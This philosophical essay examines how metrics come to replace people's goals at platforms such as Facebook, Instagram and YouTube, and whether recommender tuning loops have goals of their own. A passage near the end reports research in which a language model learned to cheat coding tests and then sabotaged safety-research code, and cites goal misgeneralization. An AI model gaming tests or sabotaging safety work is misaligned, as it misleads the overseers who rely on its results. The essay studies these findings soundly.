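Lawyers who treat a company's systems as its mind can find a purpose in those systems without asking what the people in the company want. But people choose the metrics and approve the launches, and what they want can change. They may adopt a number because it tracks something they care about and end up caring about the number itself. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture.

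In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, Nguyen describes how a journal ranking replaced his own goals. He took up philosophy because he loved questions such as what life means and why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals by status, and that the top ones mostly publish technical work on narrow problems. He became obsessed with moving up the ranking and wrote papers that bored him.

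### From proxy to goal

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, gives three conditions:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, present a simplified and usually quantified version of a value.
3. The agent adopts this version unmodified, and it comes to dominate the agent's decisions in that area.

The third condition excludes people who keep a proxy under control. Someone might count her steps for her health, ask after a few months whether she feels better, and stop if she doesn't. Nguyen contrasts this with a relative's two friends, who refused to go to the opera on holiday because they would not get enough steps.

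A metric can capture a person's values without changing how she describes them. An academic may still say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, and suspects that it is as common as capture that also changes how people describe their values. It would be easy to miss at a platform, where executives could sincerely want viewers to be glad they had watched and still judge every change by minutes of viewing.

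People can also chase a number without caring about it. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Schools with a distinctive mission, such as serving a poor local community, fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants. Administrators had to pursue the ranking even if their own values stayed the same. But most prospective students seemed to care about the rank itself, and used it instead of asking what they wanted from a legal education. Nguyen considers the students a clear case of value capture, but says bad incentives could explain the schools' behaviour.

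### Why people take over a ready-made measure

Nguyen's explanation is partly about how people reason in private. People tend to trust ideas that are easy to take in, and numbers are familiar and easy to compare. A clear target is also a relief, because players of a game know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done it, which is seldom true of someone trying to be a good teacher or friend.

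Numbers also make it easier to justify a decision to others. A manager can defend a change to another department in one sentence by reporting that it raised minutes by 0.3%, while a colleague who thinks it made the feed duller has to explain what "duller" means to people who may not have noticed. Nguyen takes this point from the historian Theodore Porter, who argued that numbers are easy to share widely because they leave out context that distant readers lack. For example, English land was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so its size depended on the soil and the weather, and only local people could judge it. A distant official can check a measurement in acres, but it leaves out how fertile the land is.

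Nguyen argues that when a metric captures people's values, they lose the chance to adjust those values to their own circumstances. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that we learn what to value by trying out goals and noticing how our lives go when we pursue them. Nguyen, for example, was miserable when he climbed rocks to advance through the difficulty grades and happy when he looked for elegant climbs. Someone who takes a measure from an institution can only accept or refuse it, as with a software licence, and agreeing to it freely doesn't make it fit any better. Nguyen thinks capture can sometimes be acceptable, since a shared target for carbon emissions or vaccinations may be worth the poor fit.

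Nguyen's 2026 book, *The Score*, compares institutions with games. According to a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, also titled *The Score*, he thinks scores work well in games because players adopt them temporarily and can quit without penalty. An employee who ignores performance targets can lose her job. He suggests keeping some distance from scores. For example, a podcaster may need subscribers to communicate but be willing to lose some to say something worthwhile.

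### Can a group be captured?

Nguyen applies his definition to individuals and to groups, including group agents and looser communities. In his experience, a university department can agree that it cares most about fostering curiosity and still make its daily decisions by whatever clear metric is at hand. His larger-scale example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became keen to climb the ranking, although a higher rank carried no concrete rewards. This suggests that a metric can replace a group's goals, but a better rank may impress voters or investors, so the governments could have been responding to incentives.

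The definition is hard to apply to a platform company, because a captured agent must get its measure from outside, and Facebook designed "meaningful social interactions" itself. Nguyen uses a separate term, value swamping, for when a measure dominates a group that helped to make it. He describes a slightly fictionalised campaign by his university's humanities departments, which set targets of 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour among the faculty. He would also have liked to push for more creative work, but the campaign left that out because nobody could track creativity over the years. Facebook's team likewise had to turn "meaningful" into something that software could count across the whole site.

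This would be swamping for the people who built the metric. It is closer to capture for an engineer who joined in 2019, because that engineer got the same formula ready-made from an employer. Publishers and political parties that began to write for the formula also got it from outside, though many of them disliked it and were responding to incentives.

Facebook's managers moved away from the metric when it no longer helped to raise daily users or visits. Nguyen would call that controlled use if they had been checking the metric against some richer value, but they were checking it against two other counts. A firm can keep correcting its metrics this way without ever returning to what it first wanted them to represent.

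### When managers mistake the measure for the strategy

Accounting researchers have studied a similar tendency in experiments. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call it surrogation, in which managers act as though a measure were the strategic goal it only represents. They draw on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager might check whether the loyalty score went up instead of asking whether customers are loyal.

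In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was more common when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several measures of the same aim. Several measures can give conflicting results, which may remind managers that none of them is the aim itself.

A follow-up study, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), tested whether involving people in the strategy reduces surrogation. People who chose the strategy were less prone to it. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy made no detectable difference. If this holds at platforms, engineers who are given a strategy and its metric are more prone to surrogation than the executives who chose both, and a meeting to discuss what the metric is for may do little to prevent it.

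A later brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, compared how people process phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to the phrases about measures. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but the experiment was not a replication of the pay experiments, and thinking of measures as concrete is different from mistaking them for the strategy.

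The sociologist Robert Merton described an older form of the problem in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A bureaucracy needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules. The officials then come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even where doing so defeats their purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a pilot on Richard Byrd's American expedition to Antarctica. Officials refused Balchen citizenship because the voyage had interrupted the five years of continuous residence that the rules required.

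Merton's officials were attached to rules, which they could fully satisfy. A metric can always go higher, so a manager attached to one always has more to do, and a tuning loop keeps supplying changes that might raise it.

### Evidence, pay and attachment

People can favour a higher number because it is evidence of something else, because their pay depends on it, or because they care about it for itself. Only the last of these is capture in the full sense, although all three can produce the same launches. To see what would distinguish them, suppose a manager gives each proposed change the score

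$$aV + (b + c)M$$

$V$ is the best estimate of the change's value to users, given all the evidence, and $M$ is the change's effect on the metric. The weight $a$ is how much she cares about users, $b$ is how much her pay depends on the metric, and $c$ is how much she cares about the metric for its own sake. If she uses the metric only as evidence, $b$ and $c$ are zero, because $V$ already reflects that evidence.

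Suppose change X has a value of 3 and raises the metric by 1, while change Y has a value of 1 and raises it by 2. All three managers care about users equally, with $a = 1$.

| Manager | $b$ | $c$ | Choice now | Choice if pay no longer depends on the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the metric as evidence | 0 | 0 | X | X |
| Raises it for pay | 3 | 0 | Y | X |
| Cares about it for itself | 0 | 3 | Y | Y |

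An observer can identify the first manager when the metric conflicts with other evidence of value, and can tell the other two apart when their rewards change. These rewards include pay, promotion, praise and keeping one's job. Companies seldom remove all of them at once, so outsiders rarely see the case in the last column.

Surrogation can look the same from outside but has a different cause. A manager who surrogates may care only about users but mistake the metric for their benefit. She would estimate the value of X at 1 and of Y at 2, and choose Y. If someone showed her the true values and she accepted them, she would switch to X without any change in her pay. More information would not change the choice of a manager who cares about the metric for itself.

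George Volichenko, the data scientist whose team wanted Instagram's break reminder on by default, worked with Meta's metrics without adopting them as his own values. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* that he left soon after the team's proposal was refused because he did not feel that "the company at large was aligned with my values". If others with similar doubts also leave, the people who remain will on average be more comfortable with the metric, even if nobody's values change.

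### Adam Mosseri's self-review

Luciano-Adams reported from the Los Angeles trial that Mosseri's 2022 goal was cultural relevance "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". That goal fits all three states.

Read literally, it makes relevance the aim and treats time and sharing as evidence of relevance. Mosseri named two measures and, as head of the app, presumably helps to choose its strategy. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that using more than one measure and helping to choose the strategy could each make surrogation less likely. Mosseri also told the jury that people sometimes spend more time on Instagram than they feel good about, and that this "definitely happens", according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a campaign group's account that quotes the transcript. But an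 app can be at the centre of teenage culture while some teenagers overuse it, so knowing this gave him no reason to stop treating time as evidence of relevance.

The document is a self-review, which suggests that pay was a motive. People write self-reviews for superiors who judge their performance, and they naturally use their superiors' terms. Nguyen notes that someone can put metrics in reports and funding requests while keeping them "at emotional arm's length". Mosseri has been paid more than $45 million since joining the company in 2008, according to Rolling Stone India's *Instagram Head Adam Mosseri Testifies, Says ‘Problematic Use’ Is Not ‘Clinical Addiction’* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project puts his pay at $40 million to $50 million for the last five years alone. Neither figure shows how much of his pay depended on time spent.

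Competition gave Mosseri another reason to want people to spend more time on Instagram. An internal analysis from 2019 attributed 40% of Instagram's year-over-year decline in time spent to TikTok, and Mosseri has called TikTok the fiercest competitor of his time at the company, as MLex reports. Immediate revenue is a weaker explanation, at least for teenagers. He testified that Instagram makes less money from them than from any other age group (Fortune (2026)). They could still matter as future adult users, or because they influence what is fashionable.

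Mosseri had faced an earlier choice between growth and well-being. In late 2019 Instagram temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to The Tech Oversight Project, a memo to Meta's leaders gave two options. Keeping the ban would protect well-being but limit growth, while lifting it without recommending the filters would limit growth less but leave a "notable well-being risk". Mosseri supported lifting the ban. The memo listed growth and well-being separately, so the company wanted growth itself, not just as a sign that users were doing well.

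Mosseri told the jury that he had been balancing all the considerations, that people get angry when a platform bans things, and that he was "never worried about any of this affecting our stock price". Rolling Stone India reports that the company eventually kept a ban on filters that promote plastic surgery. A colleague had warned that a broad ban would make Instagram less competitive in Asia, and Mosseri largely agreed. Staying competitive is a reason to want growth as a means to something else, without valuing the metric itself.

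The review alone therefore doesn't establish capture. A better test would be a year in which teenagers spent more time and shared more on Instagram, while new trends increasingly started elsewhere. If Mosseri reported that year as a failure, he was using the measures as evidence. If he reported it as a success, he might be protecting his pay or might have come to care about the measures themselves, and only a change in how Meta judged him could show which.

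One piece of testimony is evidence against the idea that time spent has replaced the goals of Meta as a whole. In August 2026 an executive told a Tennessee jury that Instagram does not optimise for time spent because its advertisements would then be less lucrative (MLex). The executive was testifying in Meta's defence, but the explanation isn't especially flattering. If the explanation is true, Meta gives up time spent when it conflicts with revenue, which a company that pursued time spent for its own sake would not do.

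### Whose goal is a captured goal?

The friends who skipped the opera really wanted more steps. The goal was their own, and the devices on their wrists had no goals. Nguyen accepts much of this. He says that people can consent to capture and be responsible for it, and that a captured person can pursue the number wholeheartedly and energetically. He objects that the goal fits her badly. Capture can therefore explain where a manager's goal came from, but the goal still belongs to the manager rather than the metric.

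The idea that a metric can replace people's goals can also serve as an excuse. An executive who earns millions while minutes rise might say that the metric replaced his goals, when the simpler explanation is that he benefited from rising minutes. Executives can also replace the metric, and they decide which numbers their subordinates' careers depend on. If a product team has come to care only about minutes, the people who set its targets bear much of the responsibility. We should therefore look for capture mainly where people keep pursuing a number after it has stopped benefiting them, or when pursuing it harms them. None of the evidence about Meta's leaders clearly shows this.

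Defenders of metrics argue that an organisation without them is harder to hold to account. A chief executive who promises only to deliver "value" can claim success whatever happens, but a promise of a four-star average from surveyed users can be checked. In *The Score*, Nguyen gives an example from New York's police, which he says he learned from the television series *The Wire*. When the police began to count arrests and closed cases, the figures at first exposed corruption and bias. Officers later learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. The danger of capture is a better reason to keep checking metrics against what users say, and to let people overrule them, than to abandon them.

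"The goal belongs to the metric" can still describe a real situation, in which people pursue whatever the metric counts, even where that departs from the purpose they adopted it for. At Facebook, for example, a team that wanted conversation would see the high score for full-stop comments as a flaw in the metric. A team captured by the metric would be pleased to get more of these comments, and would lose interest in them once someone changed the scoring rule. The goal would still be held by the team's members, but whoever defined the metric would have decided what it was.

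## Does the tuning loop have a goal of its own?

When a team comes to care about minutes watched for their own sake, its members hold that goal. But software does much of the work of raising the number, ranking videos and learning from what viewers do without anyone thinking about it. The computer scientists Nello Cristianini and Teresa Scantamburlo and the philosopher James Ladyman argue that such software, together with its users, can be an agent with a goal of its own.

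### The argument from social machines

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, start from three definitions:

- An agent is any system that can choose among several actions, where the choice affects something in its environment.
- An agent is autonomous if its own internal states and processes determine its choices, in a way that depends on its past and present dealings with the environment.
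- An autonomous agent is goal-driven if we can model it as choosing actions for their expected results. On average it must do better than random at bringing about some outcome, and that outcome is its goal.

None of this requires feelings or awareness, so ant colonies and companies can qualify, not just people. So can social machines, in which people carry out some of the steps.

The simplest example Cristianini and colleagues give is the ESP game, an online game that pairs strangers at random and shows both the same picture. The players can't communicate and score only when they type the same word, so the best strategy is to type the most obvious description. They play for points, but the game produces accurate labels for pictures. Its inventors, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, calculated in 2004 that 5,000 people playing round the clock could label over 400 million pictures in a month.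 Cristianini and colleagues conclude that a system can have a goal that its participants don't share or even know about.

They see YouTube's recommender the same way. Each viewer picks something to watch, and the software uses these picks to steer later viewers towards a result such as more viewing time. No viewer controls that result, and nobody at YouTube decides which video a particular viewer sees next. By contrast, Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, isn't autonomous, because a customer decides what the workers should do.

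Cristianini and colleagues argue that YouTube's recommender can be autonomous even if the company's staff gave it its goal. They use "autonomy" to mean choosing how to reach a goal, which can itself be set from outside. American eels, for example, all migrate to the Sargasso Sea. No eel chose that destination, but each finds its own way there according to its circumstances.

The reply is fair, since people didn't choose to feel hunger either, yet their search for food is still their own. But it leaves open whose goal the recommender pursues. Cristianini and colleagues call the goal "externally set" in one passage, but elsewhere describe the goals of such systems as emergent and different from what the designers intended. The software and its users may simply be serving the firm if the goal comes from outside, but if it emerges from their interaction, the firm may be running a system whose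 aim differs from its own.

To decide between these, we have to know which of a system's many effects is its goal, and "better than random" is too weak a standard. In the example with three videos, showing C yields 1.08 expected minutes of viewing, while picking a video at random yields 0.66. The software beats random choice by 64%, so viewing time qualifies as its goal. But watching videos also drains phone batteries. If the drain is proportional to viewing time, the software drains batteries 64% more than random choice would, so by this standard draining batteries is also its goal.

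### Purpose as feedback

The definition derives from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object, living or not, by relating its inputs to its outputs without looking at its internal structure. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

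Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". This is very broad, because people can interpret almost anything that way. Their paper also describes a narrower class of behaviour, in which signals from the goal keep correcting the action. For example, a homing torpedo changes course when it drifts off target. A gun can't correct its own aim, although it serves the purpose of whoever fires it.

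Feedback explains why draining batteries isn't the platform's goal. The platform measures the minutes people spend on it and rejects changes that lower them, but it doesn't measure battery use. If a new kind of phone used hardly any power, nothing in the loop would push the drain back up.

A platform gets feedback on many quantities. X's ranking software responds to predicted replies and complaints, and launch reviewers consider guardrail metrics as well as the main metric. We can learn from this feedback which quantities affect the system's behaviour, but not which it pursues as ends and which only as means.

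### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Cristianini and colleagues identify a system's goal using the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does", which comes from Stafford Beer, a management consultant and cybernetician. They define an autonomous agent's goal as the net effect of its choices. Cristianini and Scantamburlo had already argued that it is pointless to distinguish intended from unintended consequences in a control system. For example, credit scores were meant to streamline banks' decisions but also changed how consumers behave, so on their view regulating consumers is a purpose of the system.

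Beer used the maxim because organisations often defend a failing system by repeating what it is for, and he saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. He also acknowledged that observers attribute purposes to systems, joking that from his home in Wales, the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by train.

In April 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the maxim is obviously false. Aashish Reddy's *Come On Scott Alexander...* repeats his examples. If the maxim were true, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of New York's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide. Alexander argued that the hospital tries to cure everyone but cancer is hard to cure, and that the emissions are a side effect.

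Many readers replied that the maxim "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) only means that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, we should consider whether it is succeeding at some other purpose. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but objected that the maxim presents it as the only explanation. He argued that a system may also fail because its task is hard or because groups with different aims are working against each other.

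He also suggested a better way to identify a purpose, which is to ask what it predicts. Suppose the hospital is on track to cure 70% of patients next year. The administrators would probably adopt a cheap way to cure even more, but they would be appalled by a proposal to get back down to 66%. We would predict both reactions if the hospital's goal were to cure as many patients as possible, but neither if its goal were to cure two-thirds of them.

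Reddy defends a limited version of the maxim. He argues that goals belong to individuals and depend on their mental states, while purposes belong to systems. An institution's founders, leaders and staff often want different things, so we can't find its purpose by averaging their goals. We can infer a system's purpose from what it reliably does when the outcomes follow from its own structure and incentives. The maxim is less useful for the hospital because the difficulty of curing cancer limits what any hospital can achieve.

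By Reddy's standard, the maxim is a reasonable starting point for a platform, since its owners could get different results by changing the ranking formula. But he also says that the purpose of a bird's wings is flight, and wings have no goal. A tuning loop could likewise have a purpose in his sense without having a goal.

The maxim also doesn't distinguish a goal from a by-product. Facebook's ranking for "meaningful social interactions" produced more comments and, by some political parties' own accounts, nastier political messages. Both effects recurred year after year for reasons built into the ranking formula. An observer who knew only the effects could call either one the purpose, and would probably choose the one that seemed more sinister.

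The writer Leah Libresco Sargeant, a reader of Alexander's blog, proposed asking whether the system would happily switch if it could have the good effect without the bad one. This test is much better because it depends on how the system would behave if the two effects could be separated. Alexander worried about who would do the switching. A charity's board and donors might gladly stop paying its chief executive a high salary if the poor got just as much help, but the chief executive might not want that.

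### When is it useful to speak of goals?

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use physics, assume it will work as designed, or treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it should do given them. People playing chess against a computer usually use the third method, because the computer's next move is easier to predict from the aim of winning than from its circuits. Dennett argues that if this method reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

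Video makers take Dennett's intentional stance when they say that "the algorithm wants watch time". They can't see the code, but they can predict that a change which keeps viewers longer will probably help a video rank higher. We can take the same stance toward the firm and predict from its desire for revenue that it will add advertisements until they drive too many users away. The stance can therefore justify talk of goals at several levels without showing that one level's goal is more basic than another's.

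Whether the tuning loop has a goal also depends on what the observer finds useful. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that every system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C can be described as having the goal of 20 °C. Any behaviour is also consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, because no action is then worse than another. We need some principle to rule out these trivial goals, and Abel and colleagues argue that the choice of principle is part of the observer's frame.

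### Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a stricter test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

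Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the other way. There is cheese on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

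Going left gives the mouse a 30% chance. If someone moves the cheese so that $q = 0.1$, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the change starts going left, which is evidence that it was going right because of where that led.

The test can also separate ends from means. The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got cheese. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese, which Kenton and colleagues call inherently valuable to the mouse. For a platform, we can similarly change how one quantity arises, or cut its link to another, and see whether the ranking changes.

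#### The ranking model alone

Suppose viewers start watching video C for four minutes after a click, down from nine. Its expected minutes fall from 1.08 to 0.48, below A's 0.6. A ranking model that has finished training still contains the old estimate, so it keeps showing C. It fails the test, as a thermostat does if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that most trained policies, the fixed rules for choosing actions that a program has learned by trial and error, also fail.

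Real ranking models take a viewer's recent history as an input, so a model might show her less of C once she has skipped it a few times. The model is following a rule it already had, but the change looks like adaptation. Whether it is adaptation depends on which changes in behaviour we count, and this is one of the reasons Abel and colleagues give for saying that agency depends on a frame.

#### The model with its users

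If the software retrains the model on each day's viewing, the model soon has a new estimate for C, and A moves to the top. The retraining system passes the test, with minutes as its goal. It can pass only because it detects the change in the world through users' behaviour, which supports Cristianini and colleagues' view that we should look at software and users together. The combined system adapts as if it were trying to raise minutes, even though the users aren't. The test also rules out battery drain as a goal, since the ranking would stay the same if watching videos used no power.

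If advertisers began paying for each visit, whatever its length, extra minutes would no longer bring in revenue. The retraining system would keep raising minutes, because nothing in its data would make it stop. So revenue isn't the system's goal, even though the firm wants it.

#### The loop with its engineers and managers

Managers would notice the missing revenue and probably choose another metric. If we count managers as part of the system, then the system responds to a change that the software and users ignored, which shows that minutes were a means to revenue.

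| System | Viewers lose patience with C | Minutes stop bringing revenue | Goal according to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Keeps showing C | Keeps showing C | None |
| Model that retrains on users' behaviour | Shows A | Keeps raising minutes | Minutes |
| Loop with engineers and managers | Shows A | Changes the metric | Revenue |

The last row assumes the managers want revenue. If they would also give up revenue once it stopped reflecting value to users, their goal would be value to users.

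YouTube's software agents fall between the retraining system and the full loop. If the ranking model's reward stopped raising the "north star" metrics, the agents would rewrite the reward with little help from people. They therefore treat the reward as a means to raising the metrics, which are the end. If the metrics stopped reflecting users' satisfaction, the agents would have no way to detect this unless someone supplied a signal.

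Outsiders can't change a platform to run these experiments, but they can sometimes learn from similar changes that happen anyway. When Facebook's ranking team found that "meaningful social interactions" no longer increased visits, it judged another strategy better. The team had evidently valued the interactions at least partly as a means of increasing visits.

#### Does the recommender aim to change its users?

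Kenton and colleagues apply their test to a proposal for making recommenders safer. Some researchers worry that a recommender rewarded for clicks will push people towards extreme views, because people who hold them are easier to predict. One suggested remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user based on their original opinions, so that changing those opinions brings no reward.

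The remedy may fail if engineers build the user model from past clicks. Suppose football videos make people into football fans, who then click more. A user model built from those clicks will predict more clicks for football videos, and the recommender will show more of them. If the videos stopped turning people into fans, the click records, the predictions and eventually the recommendations would change. The recommender adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that the influence is goal-directed.

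Retraining can turn a by-product, such as a change in people's interests, into one of the means by which the system raises its score, even if no engineer intended the change and the formula has no term for it. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, likewise argue that software whose reward depends on what users do benefits from steering them. The nastier party messages in Poland seem different, because if the parties had kept their tone and people had commented just as much, nothing in Facebook's ranking would have pushed the parties to become nastier.

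### A trained model may not pursue its training objective

A recommender trained on clicks need not have clicks as a goal, though people often say it "wants" them. The training objective is a standard for choosing among possible models, and the chosen model need not contain that standard as a goal. In many recommenders the objective is accuracy, so training also rewards the model for correctly predicting that nobody will click. A separate formula then ranks posts using the model's predictions. Neither the predictions nor the formula amounts to a desire for clicks.

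Models that do learn to choose actions can learn a different goal from the one they were trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not determine which goal the program learned.

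*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, provides more recent evidence from a large language model trained on programming tasks where it could cheat to pass the tests. The model learned to cheat and then also misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. In another run, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere. Cheating received the same reward in both runs, so the reward alone did not determine how the model behaved outside training.

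These experiments didn't involve feeds, and a conventional ranking model probably has no goals in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The findings are more relevant to the language-model agents that now write ranking code at YouTube, Meta and NetEase. Such an agent can read that a metric has stopped working and change its plan without retraining, so it might pass the causal test by itself. We would then have to find out whether it pursues the metric in its instructions, a goal it learned in training, or a mixture of the two.

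A tuning loop can also change what the models inside it pursue. In a simple test by Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer loop often led a program to give up immediate reward, even though its training objective stayed the same.

### Where does the loop end?

The causal test gives different goals for different systems, so whether the tuning loop has a goal of its own depends on where we draw its boundary. Either choice raises a problem for the view that it does. If we leave the managers out, the loop pursues a metric that it can't replace when the metric goes wrong. If we include them, the loop can change its goal, but it then contains the launch reviews, the people with authority and the procedures for using that authority, which are most of what makes a firm a candidate for group agency.

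*Social Machinery and Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the social-machines paper by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, says that an excavator isn't autonomous but an excavator with its driver is. This is true by the draft's definition, yet nobody would say that the combination wanted a trench and the driver was just a part of it. Cristianini and Scantamburlo would exclude such cases by requiring that participants be unable to control the whole system. YouTube's viewers meet this condition, but its executives don't, because they can replace the metric.

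Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the investigator includes, and that if the real objective is missing, the test will label whatever leads to it as the objective. For example, if we leave revenue out of the analysis of a platform, minutes will look like the final goal.

We could try to let the system define its own boundary. *When is an action caused from within* (2019) describes a stricter definition of an agent, which requires stable borders that the agent defines and maintains itself. A firm comes closer to meeting this definition than a tuning loop does, because the firm hires and dismisses people, owns the servers and decides which software to run. Cristianini and colleagues note that a recommender must perform well to keep its users, whose behaviour it needs to keep working, and they compare this to how living things maintain themselves.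 But the loop maintains only its supply of users this way, and the firm pays for everything else.

Drawing the system's boundary too widely can also hide the separate goals of the groups inside it. Alexander discusses San Francisco, where some groups build shelters for homeless people and others fight policies that would force people into them. An observer who treats all these groups as one system might conclude that its purpose is to preserve homelessness, although each group is doing roughly what it claims to do. Someone who treats Facebook's growth and integrity teams as a single loop could make a similar mistake.

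#### The best reply

A defender of the loop can say that the dilemma asks for too much, because having a goal doesn't require the power to choose it, as the eels show. A sheepdog rounds up sheep because a farmer trained it to, and the farmer can retrain it or sell it. The dog is still the one chasing the sheep, and it responds when they change direction even if the farmer is asleep. In the same way, the loop can pursue minutes while the firm pursues revenue through it.

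This seems right, but it gives the loop only a goal borrowed from the managers. An independent goal would have to stay the same if the managers wanted something else. We can apply the causal test by changing what they want and seeing whether the loop changes direction. Suppose a new chief executive prefers viewers' ratings to minutes. If she changes the launch metric and the platform starts showing A, the goal depended on the managers. Suppose instead that bonuses, advertising contracts and sales forecasts all depend on minutes, so her staff find reasons to reject each change that lowers minutes, and the board eventually replaces her. Including the managers in the system would then leave its goal unchanged, because what they want would make no difference to what it pursues. The loop's goal would also differ from the chief executive's.

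Real cases mostly resemble the first possibility. YouTube's leaders replaced views with watch time, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had done well in its own launch tests. Instagram eventually turned its break reminder on by default for teenagers, so its leaders apparently could have made the change earlier but were unwilling to.

The second possibility is harder to observe, because leaders who expect to fail may never try to change the metric, and outsiders would see only that it stayed in place. It would also be a matter of degree. For about four years after YouTube set its target of a billion hours a day in 2012, its tuning loop could select changes that raised viewing time, and few of those choices required anyone to decide again what the platform was for. It makes sense to say that the loop was pursuing viewing time during those years. But the company's leaders had chosen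 that goal, and we have no evidence that the loop would have kept to it if they had chosen another.

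## Could the goal be no one's?

From 2012, YouTube repeatedly tuned its platform to increase viewing time, a goal its leaders had chosen. Other effects that platforms steadily produce are harder to trace to anyone. For example, as far as the leaked documents show, nobody at Facebook wanted Polish political parties to become nastier.

An outcome that is "no one's goal" may be an unowned goal, which a system steers towards although no person or firm has adopted it, or a by-product, which nothing steers towards. If a platform removes the cause of the outcome, a by-product should not return, but an outcome the system steers towards is likely to recur in another way.

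### Blocking the usual route

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings stay pressed against a card placed in their way, while Romeo climbs a wall or finds a way round it. The filings can follow only one path, but "with the lover it is the end which is fixed". Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, similarly treat persistence and plasticity as the two signs of a goal-directed system. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity usually means reaching the same end from different starting points.

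We can test a platform this way by blocking the usual way it produces an outcome, leaving the tuning loop running, and seeing whether the outcome returns. In an invented example, a loop keeps changes that raise the number of comments, and 30 of every 100 comments come from quarrels. Engineers then hide hostile replies, which leaves 70 comments for every 100 there were before. Two new features are ready for testing.

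| Version | Comments | Comments from quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| After the block | 70 | 0 |
| With photo prompts | 95 | 0 |
| With provocative polls | 85 | 15 |

The loop keeps the photo prompts. Comments nearly recover and quarrels don't, so the loop was pursuing comments. If the polls had been the only option, quarrels would have come back too, but only because they bring comments. So an outcome's return shows that the loop pursues it for its own sake only if the loop could have achieved everything else equally well without it. An outcome may also fail to return simply because the loop had no other way to produce it.

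The closest observed case for outrage is Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions in a post's score, which suggested that the anger was a by-product. It was a weak blocked-route test because hostile comments still raised a post's score, which left much of the route open. Users also stayed just as active, so the tuning loop had no lost activity to recover.

The nearest case for minutes watched is YouTube's experiment with tabloid-style videos, in which watch time fell at first and later recovered. But the recovery may have come from viewers changing their habits, rather than from the software or the engineers searching for replacements.

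Suppose a law bans autoplay, and people watch 10% less on a site that tunes for minutes watched. The tuning loop still keeps whatever changes raise that number. Over the following year it will probably select longer videos, better previews or more notifications and recover some of the loss, without needing instructions to make up for the ban.

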